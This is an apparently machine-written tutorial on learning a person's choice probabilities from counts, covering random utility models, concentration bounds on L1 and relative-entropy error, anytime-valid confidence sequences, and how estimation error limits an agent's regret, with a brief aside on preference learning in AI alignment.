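# Learning a person's choice distribution from samples: how counting errors turn into loss of value

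## What does it mean to learn how a person chooses by counting?

A person who meets the same options again and again rarely picks the same one every time. Their choice distribution is the set of probabilities that they pick each option in a given situation. An agent that has to act before the person does, such as an assistant that books travel or a shop that orders stock, needs to estimate those probabilities. The simplest way is to count. If a commuter took the morning train on 52 of the last 100 trips, the agent estimates the probability of the morning train as 0.52.

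A probability estimated by counting is probably a little wrong. The study of learning a choice distribution from samples asks how wrong it is likely to be, and how much an agent loses by acting on it as if it were exact. The loss depends on more than the size of the error, because an agent can misjudge the probabilities badly and still choose the right action, or misjudge them by a few hundredths and choose the wrong one. The mathematics of the error comes from statistics, and the reasons for treating a choice as a matter of chance come from psychology and economics.

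### Why treat a choice as a random draw?

People's choices vary even when nothing visible has changed and they aren't deliberately choosing at random. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment by Sippel (1997) in which 11 of 12 subjects failed to repeat their choice when they were given the same set of options again.

Limited attention is one reason a person's choices vary. Gul and colleagues model a consumer who optimises as well as limited attention and cognitive ability allow, rather than attributing the variation to measurement error. *Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (Ghaderi, 2026) models a person who attends to only some attributes of the options and chooses based on those. A commuter who thinks about crowding on Monday and about the connecting bus on Tuesday may well take different trains, even though the timetable and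 the commuter's tastes are the same on both days.

People also choose less consistently when they hardly care which option they get. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) gave participants 57 pairs of lotteries. They used 20 pairs to estimate each participant's utility function (a numerical scale of how much the person values each outcome) and tested the estimates on the other 37. Participants were less consistent when the estimated utilities of the two lotteries were close.

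Other researchers, including Agranov and Ortoleva, had argued that people randomise on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some do when offered a coin to flip, but the mixtures participants picked openly did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In a further experiment, where flipping a coin cost money, participants chose to flip only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. The dispute has some bearing on counting because a person who wants an even mixture might simply alternate, and alternating choices are easier to predict than coin tosses.

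A person's choices can also look random because the agent cannot see the facts behind them. Suppose the commuter takes the noon train exactly on the days with a dentist's appointment or a late meeting. Someone who can read the commuter's diary can predict every trip, but an assistant without it sees only that the commuter takes the noon train three times in ten. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts this view with an older one. The psychologists L. L. Thurstone and R. Duncan Luce took individual choice to be inherently probabilistic, whereas the economist Daniel McFadden took it to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the alternatives.

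The two readings are nearly equivalent for counting. McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field, that a single subject who draws a new utility function on each occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utility functions, sampled one person at a time. But if unseen facts cause some of the randomness, the choice distribution depends on what the agent can observe as well as on the person. For example, if the assistant can see the diary, one situation splits into two, days with an appointment and days without, each with its own choice probabilities.

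### Luce's rule and random utility

In a classic account of these probabilities, Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive value, and that a person picks an option with probability equal to its value divided by the sum of the values of all the options on offer. Suppose the morning, noon and evening trains have values 5, 3 and 2, so their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the railway cancels the noon train, the probabilities become 5/7 for the morning and 2/7 for the evening, or about 0.71 and 0.29. The odds of morning against evening are still 5 to 2. This property, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the rule very convenient but is also its weakness.

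Random utility goes back to Thurstone's work of 1927. Each time a person chooses, every option x gets a score w(x) + ε(x), where w(x) is a fixed part and ε(x) is random noise, and the person takes the option with the highest score. The noise seldom changes the choice when the fixed parts are far apart but often does when they are close together, which fits the wavering that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues measured.

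The two accounts meet in one formula. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out, suppose the noise terms are independent of one another and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability of choosing x is then

exp(σ·w(x)) / Σ exp(σ·w(y)),

where the sum runs over all the options y on offer, and σ is a positive number that is larger when the noise is smaller. This is the logit formula. Calling exp(σ·w(x)) the value of x turns it into Luce's rule. With σ = 1, the three trains get their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from fixed parts of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, the natural logarithms of 5, 3 and 2. As σ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the option with the highest fixed part, and the textbook consumer who never wavers comes back as a special case.

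An agent that counts needs only the weaker assumption behind both formulas, that in a given situation the person chooses each option with some probability.

### The estimate

Suppose the person has k options. Write p(x) for the true probability of choosing option x. The k probabilities add up to 1, and the agent does not know them. It has watched n past choices. The standard assumption is that these are independent draws: every choice comes from the same p, and knowing the earlier choices would not change the probabilities for the next one. (Habits and moods can break this assumption in real people.)

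The empirical-frequency model is the estimate p̂(x) ("p-hat of x"), the number of times the person chose x divided by n. McFadden describes each response as a draw from a multinomial distribution, the many-sided version of a coin toss, and notes that the observed relative frequencies are consistent estimates, meaning that they approach the true probabilities as the number of repetitions goes to infinity. This result does not show how accurate the estimates are for an agent that must act after only 100 observations.

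### Acting on the estimate

The agent has M possible actions. If it takes action a and the person then chooses x, the payoff is u(a,x). The payoff range R is the largest possible payoff minus the smallest. The true expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the true probability p(x) of each choice x, or Σ p(x)·u(a,x).

For example, an assistant must book a commuter's train ticket in advance. The commuter will take the morning, noon or evening train with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Booking the right train is worth 1 and booking the wrong one is worth 0, so R = 1. The assistant can also buy a flexible ticket, which costs more but is valid on any train, and this is worth 0.45 whichever train the commuter takes. The commuter therefore has k = 3 options and the assistant has M = 4 actions.

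| Action | Payoff if the commuter takes the morning train | Noon train | Evening train | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book morning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Book noon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Book evening | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Buy flexible ticket | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Booking the morning train is narrowly the best action. The margin Δ is the gap in true expected payoff between the best action and the next best, here 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05.

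The assistant cannot see the last column because it does not know p. It has only a record of 100 past choices. The plug-in rule treats p̂ as the true distribution, calculates the expected payoff of each action, and takes the action with the highest. The resulting loss, called regret, is the true expected payoff of the best action minus that of the action the assistant took.

Suppose the record contains 44 morning trips, 34 noon trips and 22 evening trips. The assistant expects 0.44 from booking the morning train and 0.45 from the flexible ticket, so it buys the flexible ticket and has a regret of 0.05. If the record had been 53, 29 and 18, the assistant would have booked the morning train and had zero regret, even though all three of its probabilities were wrong.

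### Measuring the error

The L1 distance measures the overall difference between p̂ and p as a single number. It is the sum over all options of the absolute error, |p̂(x) − p(x)|. For the record of 44, 34 and 22, the absolute errors are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, so the L1 distance is 0.12. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when no option has positive probability in both.

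Half the L1 distance is the total variation distance, which is 0.06 in this case. It is the largest error p̂ makes in the probability of any set of options. For example, the set "noon or evening" has an estimated probability of 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.56 and a true probability of 0.50, an error of 0.06. The L1 distance is halved because it counts misplaced probability twice. Both distributions add up to 1, so the overestimates and underestimates have equal totals, and the L1 distance includes both.

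The agent cannot compute either distance, since both depend on the unknown p. It can still get a guarantee from a concentration inequality, a theorem that bounds the probability that a quantity computed from a sample differs greatly from its expected or true value. Such a guarantee holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the probability refers to the draw of the sample.

Imagine a thousand assistants, each of which has watched its own run of 100 choices by the same commuter. The commuter's p is the same for all of them, but their records differ. About 136 of the assistants will have counted 44 or fewer morning trips, and the rest 45 or more. So the statement "the observed morning share is at least 0.45" holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the failure probability δ is 0.14. This guarantee applies to the procedure of watching 100 choices and counting, not to any one record.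 Once an assistant has its record, the observed share is either close to the true probability or it isn't, and the assistant cannot tell which from the record alone. The failure probability is also not the chance that the commuter does something unusual tomorrow.

### Where alignment theory meets the problem

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, work with the same set-up because their systems learn from people's choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains the connection for programs that generate text. An expert who writes a model answer to a question is making a choice, as is a rater who marks one answer as better than another, so models of discrete choice apply to both. In one stage of training, developers have the system imitate the experts' answers. In another, they fit a scoring function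 to the raters' judgements, typically with the logit formula, and then train the system to produce answers that score highly.

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI agent that chooses from a menu on a person's behalf. With probability α the agent follows the person's Luce rule, and with probability 1 − α it follows a Luce rule based on its own values. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and distinguishes it from alignment, which is the similarity between the agent's values and the person's. An agent with α = 1 chooses exactly as the person would, even if its own values are the reverse. To do this, it must know how the person would choose, and in practice it has to learn that from a limited number of observations.

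More observations reduce sampling error, the gap between p̂ and p that exists because n is finite, but they do not correct a model of the wrong form. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers the clip in which it moves left. A learning agent that knows the true layout, and assumes the person knows it too, wrongly concludes that the person wants the robot on the left, and more comparisons would only strengthen that conclusion.

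Luce's rule can go wrong in a similar way. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection in 1960, and McFadden illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. In his example, people offered any two of the three choose each half the time. An agent that has seen only those two-way choices and assumes Luce's rule must give all three equal values, so it predicts a probability of 1/3 for each when all are on offer. But people still choose between "pony" and "bicycle" as before, so the actual probabilities are 1/2 for the pony and 1/4 for each bicycle. The agent's prediction is off by 1/3 in L1 distance, or 1/6 in total variation distance, however many two-way choices it has seen. Gul and colleagues discuss an equivalent case with two buses and a train, and observe that no set of Luce values can reproduce this behaviour or even come close to it.

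An agent that counts three-way choices directly avoids this error, because p̂ does not require the probabilities to follow a formula. It does assume that every recorded choice was drawn independently from the same fixed p, and that tomorrow's situation will match the recorded one. If the commuter's office changes its opening hours, the 100 past trips describe a distribution that no longer applies, and more trips recorded under the old hours would only describe that distribution more precisely.

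## How far can the observed frequencies lie from the true ones?

If the commuter's trips are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the only error in p̂ is sampling error, which statisticians can bound without knowing p. The expected error is easy to bound, but an agent also needs to know how far the error from an unlucky sample could exceed it, which requires a concentration inequality.

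### The average error

For a single option x, each past choice either was x or wasn't, so the count behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p(x). Averaged over all possible samples, p̂(x) equals p(x) exactly, a property that statisticians call being unbiased. Its variance, the average squared error, is

p(x)(1 − p(x)) / n.

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which roughly measures the size of a typical error. With 100 trips, the standard deviations of the commuter's observed frequencies are 0.050 for the morning train, 0.046 for the noon train and 0.040 for the evening train.

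An average absolute error is never larger than the standard deviation, so the expected L1 distance is at most the sum of the three standard deviations, 0.136. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) uses an exact formula for the average absolute error of a coin-tossing count, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre. For the commuter, this formula gives an expected L1 distance of 0.108. The record of 44, 34 and 22 trips is quite ordinary, since its L1 distance of 0.12 is close to that average.

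An agent that does not know p cannot work out these standard deviations, but it can use a bound that holds for every p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of k numbers is at most √k times the square root of the sum of their squares. Here the squares are the variances, and they add up to (1 − Σ p(x)²)/n. The sum Σ p(x)² is never less than 1/k, the value it takes when all options are equally likely. Putting these together,

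expected L1 distance ≤ √k · √((1 − 1/k)/n) = √((k − 1)/n).

For the commuter, the bound is √(2/100), or 0.141. For a person with 1,000 options and 100,000 recorded choices, it is 0.100. The bound depends roughly on the number of observations per option, and an agent needs four times as many to halve it.

### Could a cleverer estimate do better?

Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, compared the empirical-frequency model with every other possible estimator by worst case, meaning the expected L1 distance under the p that makes that distance largest. With k fixed and n growing, the empirical-frequency model's worst case approaches √(2(k − 1)/(πn)), about 20% below the simple bound. No other estimator has a smaller worst case in this limit.

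The number of options, k, may also be large compared with n. Han and colleagues give the example of Chinese, which has at least 80,000 characters. They show that if n grows in proportion to k, with c observations per option, the worst-case error of the best estimator shrinks like 1/√c, and counting achieves this rate. If n grows more slowly than k, no estimator's worst-case error goes to zero.

Getting within an L1 distance of ε therefore takes on the order of k/ε² observations, whatever the method. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, points to Assouad's lemma as a standard tool for proving this. In the argument, the options are grouped into pairs, and a coin toss decides which option in each pair has probability (1 + γ)/k and which has (1 − γ)/k. To learn p, the agent has to work out which option is more likely in each of the k/2 pairs. This takes about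 1/γ² observations of a pair, and only two in every k observations fall on any given pair, so the agent needs about k/γ² observations in all. With far fewer, it gets a sizeable share of the pairs wrong, and the L1 distance between its estimate and p is then of the same order as γ.

The number of samples needed is of order k/ε² in the worst case, which occurs when the distribution is nearly uniform. A person with a few strong favourites can be learned from fewer samples. Smoothing the counts can also help for particular distributions, but it cannot improve on the order k/ε² in general.

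If the number of options has no limit, the error can shrink much more slowly. Han and colleagues consider every distribution whose entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is at most some number H. The worst-case error of counting over this class is about 2H/ln n for large n, so halving it means squaring the number of observations, for example from a thousand to a million.

### One option at a time

An average is little comfort to an agent whose one sample happens to be bad. The basic guarantee for a single option is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

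Pr(|p̂(x) − p(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error. For any positive λ, the count exceeds its mean by at least nε exactly when exp(λ · (count − mean)) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Because the observations are independent, the average of this exponential is a product of n factors, one per observation, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(n(λ²/8 − λε)). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the probability of an error of at least nε in either direction is at most 2exp(−2nε²).

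With 100 trips and δ = 0.05, the inequality puts the observed morning share within 0.136 of the true share with probability at least 95%. The three standard deviations also add up to 0.136, but this is a coincidence. The inequality is somewhat loose because it has to hold for every p. For example, Hoeffding's bound on the chance of counting 44 or fewer morning trips is exp(−0.72), or about 49%, whereas the actual chance is about 14%.

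To get from one option to the L1 distance, the crudest way is to treat the options separately. If the L1 distance is at least ε, at least one of the k errors must be ε/k or more. The union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, then gives

Pr(L1 ≥ ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2nε²/k²).

Berend and Kontorovich rightly call this estimate crude. For the commuter, it guarantees an L1 distance of at most 0.46 with 95% confidence. For 1,000 options and 100,000 observations, it guarantees nothing, since the right-hand side is still about 900 when ε takes its largest possible value of 2. The estimate is crude because it divides ε by k. With a thousand options, a single option is very unlikely to account for a large L1 distance.

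### All sets of options at once

A better argument uses the total variation distance. If the L1 distance is at least ε, the total variation distance is at least ε/2, so some set of options has an observed share that exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. Whether a choice falls in a given set is again a coin toss, so the one-sided Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability of such an excess by exp(−nε²/2) for each set.

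There are 2^k sets of options. Two of them can never be wrong, because the empty set always has probability 0 and the full set probability 1. A union bound over the rest gives

Pr(L1 ≥ ε) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

Weissman, Ordentlich and colleagues published this bound in 2003 as part of a stronger result. Qian, Fruit and colleagues note in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (2018) that the bound is central to the proof for UCRL, a well-known algorithm in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error.

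To turn the bound into a guarantee, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / n).

The commuter has six sets of options whose observed frequencies can be wrong. With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound on the total error is √(2 ln(120)/100), or 0.31, a third less than the 0.46 from treating the options separately. For 1,000 options and 100,000 observations, the bound is 0.118.

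The true 95% figure for the commuter is lower still. The three errors add up to zero, so the L1 distance is twice the largest error in absolute value, and we can calculate the figure directly from the binomial distribution. The L1 distance is 0.22 or less in more than 95% of records.

### Starting from the mean

The other standard proof starts from the expected L1 distance and bounds how far the distance in a sample is likely to exceed it. It uses an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. The inequality applies to any quantity computed from independent observations, provided that changing one observation cannot change the quantity by much.

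Suppose one recorded trip had been at noon instead of in the morning. The morning share falls by 1/n and the noon share rises by 1/n, so the L1 distance changes by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

Pr(L1 ≥ expected L1 + t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2).

Solving for t, the L1 distance exceeds its mean by √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) or more with probability at most δ. Berend and Kontorovich combine this with their bound on the mean, which is √(k/n). With the slightly smaller √((k − 1)/n), the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

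L1 ≤ √((k − 1)/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

For the commuter, the second term is 0.245. Adding the 0.136 from the standard deviations gives a bound of 0.38, or 0.39 for an agent that has to use the worst-case mean of 0.141. Both are larger than the 0.31 from the bound over sets, so the bound over sets is better here. With 1,000 options and 100,000 observations, the two terms are 0.100 and 0.008. Their sum, 0.108, is better than the 0.118 from the bound over sets.

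The order reverses because the two proofs combine the same ingredients differently. Leaving out small corrections and multiplying through by √n, the comparison is between

√(1.39k + 2 ln(1/δ)) for sets, and √k + √(2 ln(1/δ)) for McDiarmid.

When k is small, the confidence term matters most. The set bound is lower there because it adds that term under the square root, while the other bound adds two square roots. When k is large, the confidence term hardly matters, and the difference comes from the multiplier on k. The square root of 1.39 is 1.18, so the set bound is nearly 18% higher. The excess comes from the union bound. Most sets share many options with other sets and tend to fail in the same samples, but the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all 2^k sets as if no two ever failed together. At 95% confidence the two bounds cross at about 154 options, whatever the value of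 n.

With many options, individual frequencies come out too high or too low at random, but the L1 distance between the observed and true frequencies hardly varies from sample to sample. For example, it is close to 0.08 in nearly every sample of 100,000 choices among 1,000 equally likely options.

A 2017 paper on reinforcement learning by Agrawal and Jia contained a mistaken lemma, in which the L1 distance is at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ, regardless of k. Qian and colleagues argue that this cannot be right because, for a uniform distribution, the L1 distance multiplied by √n settles near a value that increases with √k as n grows. With 1,000 options and 100,000 observations, the lemma would limit the L1 distance to at most 0.008, a tenth of the actual average.

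McDiarmid's inequality needs independent observations, but they can come from different distributions. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves the same bound for this case, with the average of those distributions in place of p. Suppose the commuter's chance of taking the morning train was 0.5 for the first 50 trips and 0.3 for the next 50, after the office changed its hours. The observed share will then lie close to the average, 0.4, which was not the true chance in either period.

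### How many observations does a given accuracy take?

Solving the set bound for n instead of ε gives a sufficient number of observations:

n ≥ 2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / ε².

Since ln(2^k) is 0.69k, the right-hand side is roughly (1.4k + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε². McDiarmid's route leads to the same form. To bring the L1 distance down to ε, it is enough for each of the two square roots to be at most ε/2, which takes 4k/ε² observations for the first and 8 ln(1/δ)/ε² for the second. Apart from the constants, both proofs arrive at

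(k + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Canonne presents both proofs and remarks that this order is also necessary. The k/ε² part comes from the argument with pairs. The log(1/δ)/ε² part is necessary even for a single coin. If two coins differ in bias by about ε, the probability that n tosses fit the wrong coin better shrinks only like exp(−C·nε²), for some constant C. So an agent that wants to be wrong less often than δ must toss at least log(1/δ)/ε² times, up to a constant factor.

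The two parts add, so when there are many options, greater confidence requires relatively few extra observations. The set bound requires 958 trips to get within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the commuter's distribution with 95% confidence, and 1,879 if the failure probability is cut a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005. For the same accuracy and 95% confidence with 1,000 options, McDiarmid's bound requires about 116,000 observations and the set bound about 139,000. The same hundredfold cut adds only 921 to the set bound's total. Halving ε quadruples n, whether there are few options or many.

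### Lopsided choices

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable coin, a fair one. A coin that nearly always lands the same way varies much less, and the stronger result of Weissman, Ordentlich and colleagues takes advantage of this. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate it as follows. Split the options into two groups in the most even way that p allows, and let π be the probability of the less likely group. Then

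Pr(L1 ≥ ε) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−n·φ(π)·ε²/4), where φ(π) = ln((1 − π)/π) / (1 − 2π).

When π is 1/2, the function φ has its minimum, 2, and the formula reduces to the plain set bound. This applies to the commuter, whose morning train has a probability of 0.5. A more regular commuter with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 has π = 0.05 and φ = 3.27, which tightens the 95% guarantee after 100 trips from 0.31 to 0.24.

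Because π depends on p, an agent can't estimate π from the recorded choices and treat the estimate as exact. It can use the refinement if it knows in advance that the person has a strong favourite.

### Measuring the error by relative entropy

The L1 distance treats an error of 0.05 the same way whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.001. Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not. It is

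D(p̂‖p) = Σ p̂(x) · ln(p̂(x)/p(x)),

and it measures how badly the record fits p. It is 0 when p̂ and p agree and grows quickly when an option turns up far more often than it should.

The classic bound on relative entropy comes from what information theorists call the method of types. A type is a list of counts, such as 44, 34 and 22. If p is the true distribution, any particular type has a probability of at most exp(−n·D(p̂‖p)). The number of possible types is the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, k − 1), which for 100 trips on three trains is 5,151. A union bound over the types gives

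Pr(D(p̂‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ C(n + k − 1, k − 1) · exp(−nε).

Mardia and colleagues reduce the factor in front. Their proof reduces a problem with k options to one with k − 1, and repeats this step until two options remain, where an easy argument shows that a factor of 2 is enough. In the commuter example, their main theorem lowers the factor from 5,151 to about 56. When observations far outnumber options, the theorem roughly halves the factor's logarithm.

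Hoeffding's inequality is much too loose for rare options, and a bound based on relative entropy is far tighter, as an example with two options shows. Suppose the commuter takes the evening train only 2% of the time, and we want to bound the probability that 100 trips include ten or more evening trains. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for errors in both directions, gives a bound of 0.56. The relative entropy between 10% and 2% is 0.084, so the relative entropy bound is 2·exp(−8.4), or about 0.0004.

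A bound on the relative entropy D also gives a bound on the L1 distance, because L1 ≤ √(2D) by Pinsker's inequality. For the record of 44, 34 and 22 trips, D is 0.0073 and √(2D) is 0.121, very close to the true L1 distance of 0.12. But guarantees obtained this way are usually weaker than direct bounds on L1, as the table shows. One row uses a theorem that Rohit Agrawal proved in 2019 and Canonne reproduces.

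| Method | 95% bound on the L1 distance, 3 options and 100 observations | 1,000 options and 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each option separately | 0.46 | No information |
| Hoeffding, all sets | 0.31 | 0.118 |
| Mean plus McDiarmid | 0.38 | 0.108 |
| Method of types, then Pinsker | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Mardia and colleagues, then Pinsker | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Agrawal, then Pinsker | 0.39 | 0.147 |

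The results of Mardia and colleagues improve on the set bound when the number of options is close to or above the number of observations. With 100 options and 90 observations, the bound on the L1 distance falls from 1.27 to 1.17. Since this distance can never exceed 2, neither bound is much use to an agent.

Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, traces the later improvements, which lead to a bound that follows from Agrawal's work. With probability at least 1 − δ, D(p̂‖p) is less than (6k + 6 ln(1/δ))/n. This bound doesn't have the logarithm of n that the method of types introduces, and Mourtada considers the question of the right order settled. The reverse divergence, D(p‖p̂), is infinite whenever the sample misses a possible option, which is one reason to smooth the counts.

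### When the options have an order

Some options come in a natural order, such as departure times or the number of loaves a customer buys. An agent may then care only about cumulative probabilities, for example the chance that the commuter leaves by noon or that a customer wants no more than four loaves. The inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz covers all such cut-offs at once. The three statisticians proved it in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990:

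Pr(some cumulative share is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as Hoeffding's for a single option and does not depend on k, the number of options. With 95% confidence, every cumulative share is within 0.136 of its true value after 100 observations, and within 0.0043 after 100,000.

This does not contradict the lower bound of k/ε², because k ordered options have only k − 1 cut-offs at which the share can be wrong, compared with 2^k − 2 sets. A set such as "an odd number of loaves" is not a cut-off, and small errors that hardly affect any cumulative share can still add up across it. Canonne also uses the inequality to bound the error for single options. The probability of one option is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities, so its error is at most twice the largest cumulative error. The number of observations needed to get every individual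 probability right to within ε therefore does not grow with k either, although the number needed to keep the sum of the errors within ε does.

### A bound computed from the record alone

The bounds that depend on k assume the agent knows how many options there are, which it often doesn't. A person choosing a restaurant or typing a search query has more possible choices than anyone could list, and a bound with k = 1,000,000 is useless unless n is also in the millions.

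Without a limit on k, no guarantee fixed in advance can cover every distribution. Berend and Kontorovich show that the L1 distance still goes to zero as n grows, whatever the distribution, but may do so arbitrarily slowly. They bound each option's contribution to the expected distance by 2p(x) if its probability p(x) is below 1/n, and by √(p(x)/n) otherwise. A choice distribution spread over an enormous number of rare options is hard to learn, and the agent cannot tell beforehand whether a person has one.

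It can tell from the record, however. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

total variation distance ≤ (1/√n) · Σ √p̂(x) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The right-hand side can be computed from the observed shares and the chosen δ. The first term is small when a few options account for most of the recorded choices, and it grows as the choices spread over more options. If 100,000 choices fall evenly on 20 options, the bound is 0.027 in total variation, or 0.054 in L1 distance, even if a million other options were available. McDiarmid's bound with k = 1,000,000 would exceed 3 here, so it would rule out no distribution.

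The formula gives a loose bound for the commuter. With 44, 34 and 22 trips, the first term is 0.17 and the second is 0.41, for a total of 0.58 in total variation, or 1.16 in L1 distance. The set bound of 0.31 is much tighter and needs only k, n and δ. Cohen and colleagues designed their bound for large samples and unknown numbers of options. In that setting, they prove a lower bound on the error that contains the same sum of square roots, and show that no other pair of an estimator and a sample-based bound can do better by more than a constant factor.

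### Checking the record more than once

All of these guarantees hold only when the number of observations is fixed in advance. But an assistant is likely to check its record after every trip and stop collecting data once the numbers look good enough, which breaks the guarantees. A 95% bound fails in one sample out of twenty at any given n, but it does not fail in exactly the same samples at n = 50 as at n = 80. Each check therefore gives the assistant another chance to be misled, and because it stops when the numbers look good, it tends to stop when the record is misleading.

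Medical statisticians ran into this problem with clinical trials. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers compare two equally good treatments and repeat a test with a 5% error rate as the data accumulate. That chance is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches certainty as the number of tests grows.

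Bounds like Hoeffding's have some slack, so the failures build up more slowly, but they still build up. The law of the iterated logarithm shows that, over an endless run of observations, an average's largest deviations from its mean shrink like √(ln ln n / n), slightly more slowly than 1/√n. A bound whose width is a constant divided by √n will therefore eventually fail, no matter how large the constant. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, explain that if an analyst computes an ordinary confidence set at every n and keeps only the values that lie in all of them, eventually no values remain.

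The simplest remedy is to divide the failure probability among the checks. *BARS* (2026), a paper on sequential sampling, allows a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at check number t. The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to exactly δ. By the union bound, the chance that any check fails is then at most δ, however many checks the agent makes. If the assistant applies this to the set bound and checks after every trip, its 95% guarantee at the hundredth check is 0.54 instead of 0.31. If it checks only once every hundred trips, its first guarantee is 0.33, so checking less often gives a tighter guarantee. With 1,000 options, the difference is small even for an agent that has checked after each of its 100,000 observations. Its guarantee is 0.120 instead of 0.118, because a smaller δ affects only the logarithmic term.

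Lindon and Malek take a different approach, which can be understood as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each of the person's choices, at odds that would be fair if the true distribution were θ. If θ is the true distribution, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, however long the betting continues. So the agent can discard every θ for which the money has ever reached 20 units, and with probability at least 95% it will never discard the true distribution.

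In the simplest version of the bet, the gambler treats every possible list of counts as equally likely, and after 100 trips on three trains there are 5,151 such lists. The gambler's money is then 1/5,151 divided by the probability of the actual record under θ. For the record of 44, 34 and 22 trips, a bet against the commuter's true distribution would have shrunk the stake to about 0.05, so that distribution is far from being discarded. The method of types has the same factor of 5,151, and the resulting 95% bound on the L1 distance is again 0.48, but it now holds at every n simultaneously. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) derives a formula of this kind that is simpler to compute and gives 0.51.

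Statisticians call a series of bounds with this property a confidence sequence. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). The law of the iterated logarithm limits how narrow such a sequence can be. As *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) explains, the narrowest achievable width for the mean of a distribution is of order √(ln ln n / n), and methods that treat the observations in blocks of geometrically increasing length attain it. Since ln ln n is below 3 even for a hundred million observations, an agent gives up fairly little accuracy to be able to stop at any time.

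## How does an error in the model become a loss of value?

A bound on the L1 distance limits how wrong p̂ can be, but a wrong estimate costs nothing until the agent acts on it. For the plug-in rule, a short inequality connects the error to the loss:

regret ≤ R × L1 distance between p̂ and p.

The proof is deterministic and works for any estimate p̂. Probability is needed only when the agent uses a concentration inequality to bound the L1 distance.

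### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Write V(a) = Σ p(x)·u(a,x) for the true expected payoff of action a, and V̂(a) = Σ p̂(x)·u(a,x) for the agent's estimate of it. The error in the estimate is

V̂(a) − V(a) = Σ (p̂(x) − p(x)) · u(a,x).

Since p̂ and p both add up to 1, the differences p̂(x) − p(x) add up to 0. Subtracting the same constant c from every payoff therefore leaves the sum unchanged. Let c be the midpoint between the largest and smallest payoffs, so that no payoff is further than R/2 from it. Then

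|V̂(a) − V(a)| ≤ Σ |p̂(x) − p(x)| · R/2 = (R/2) × L1 distance.

The error in an action's value is at most R times the total variation distance, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Payoffs between 100 and 101, for example, give R = 1. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), which trains agents on people's corrections, includes this bound among its lemmas.

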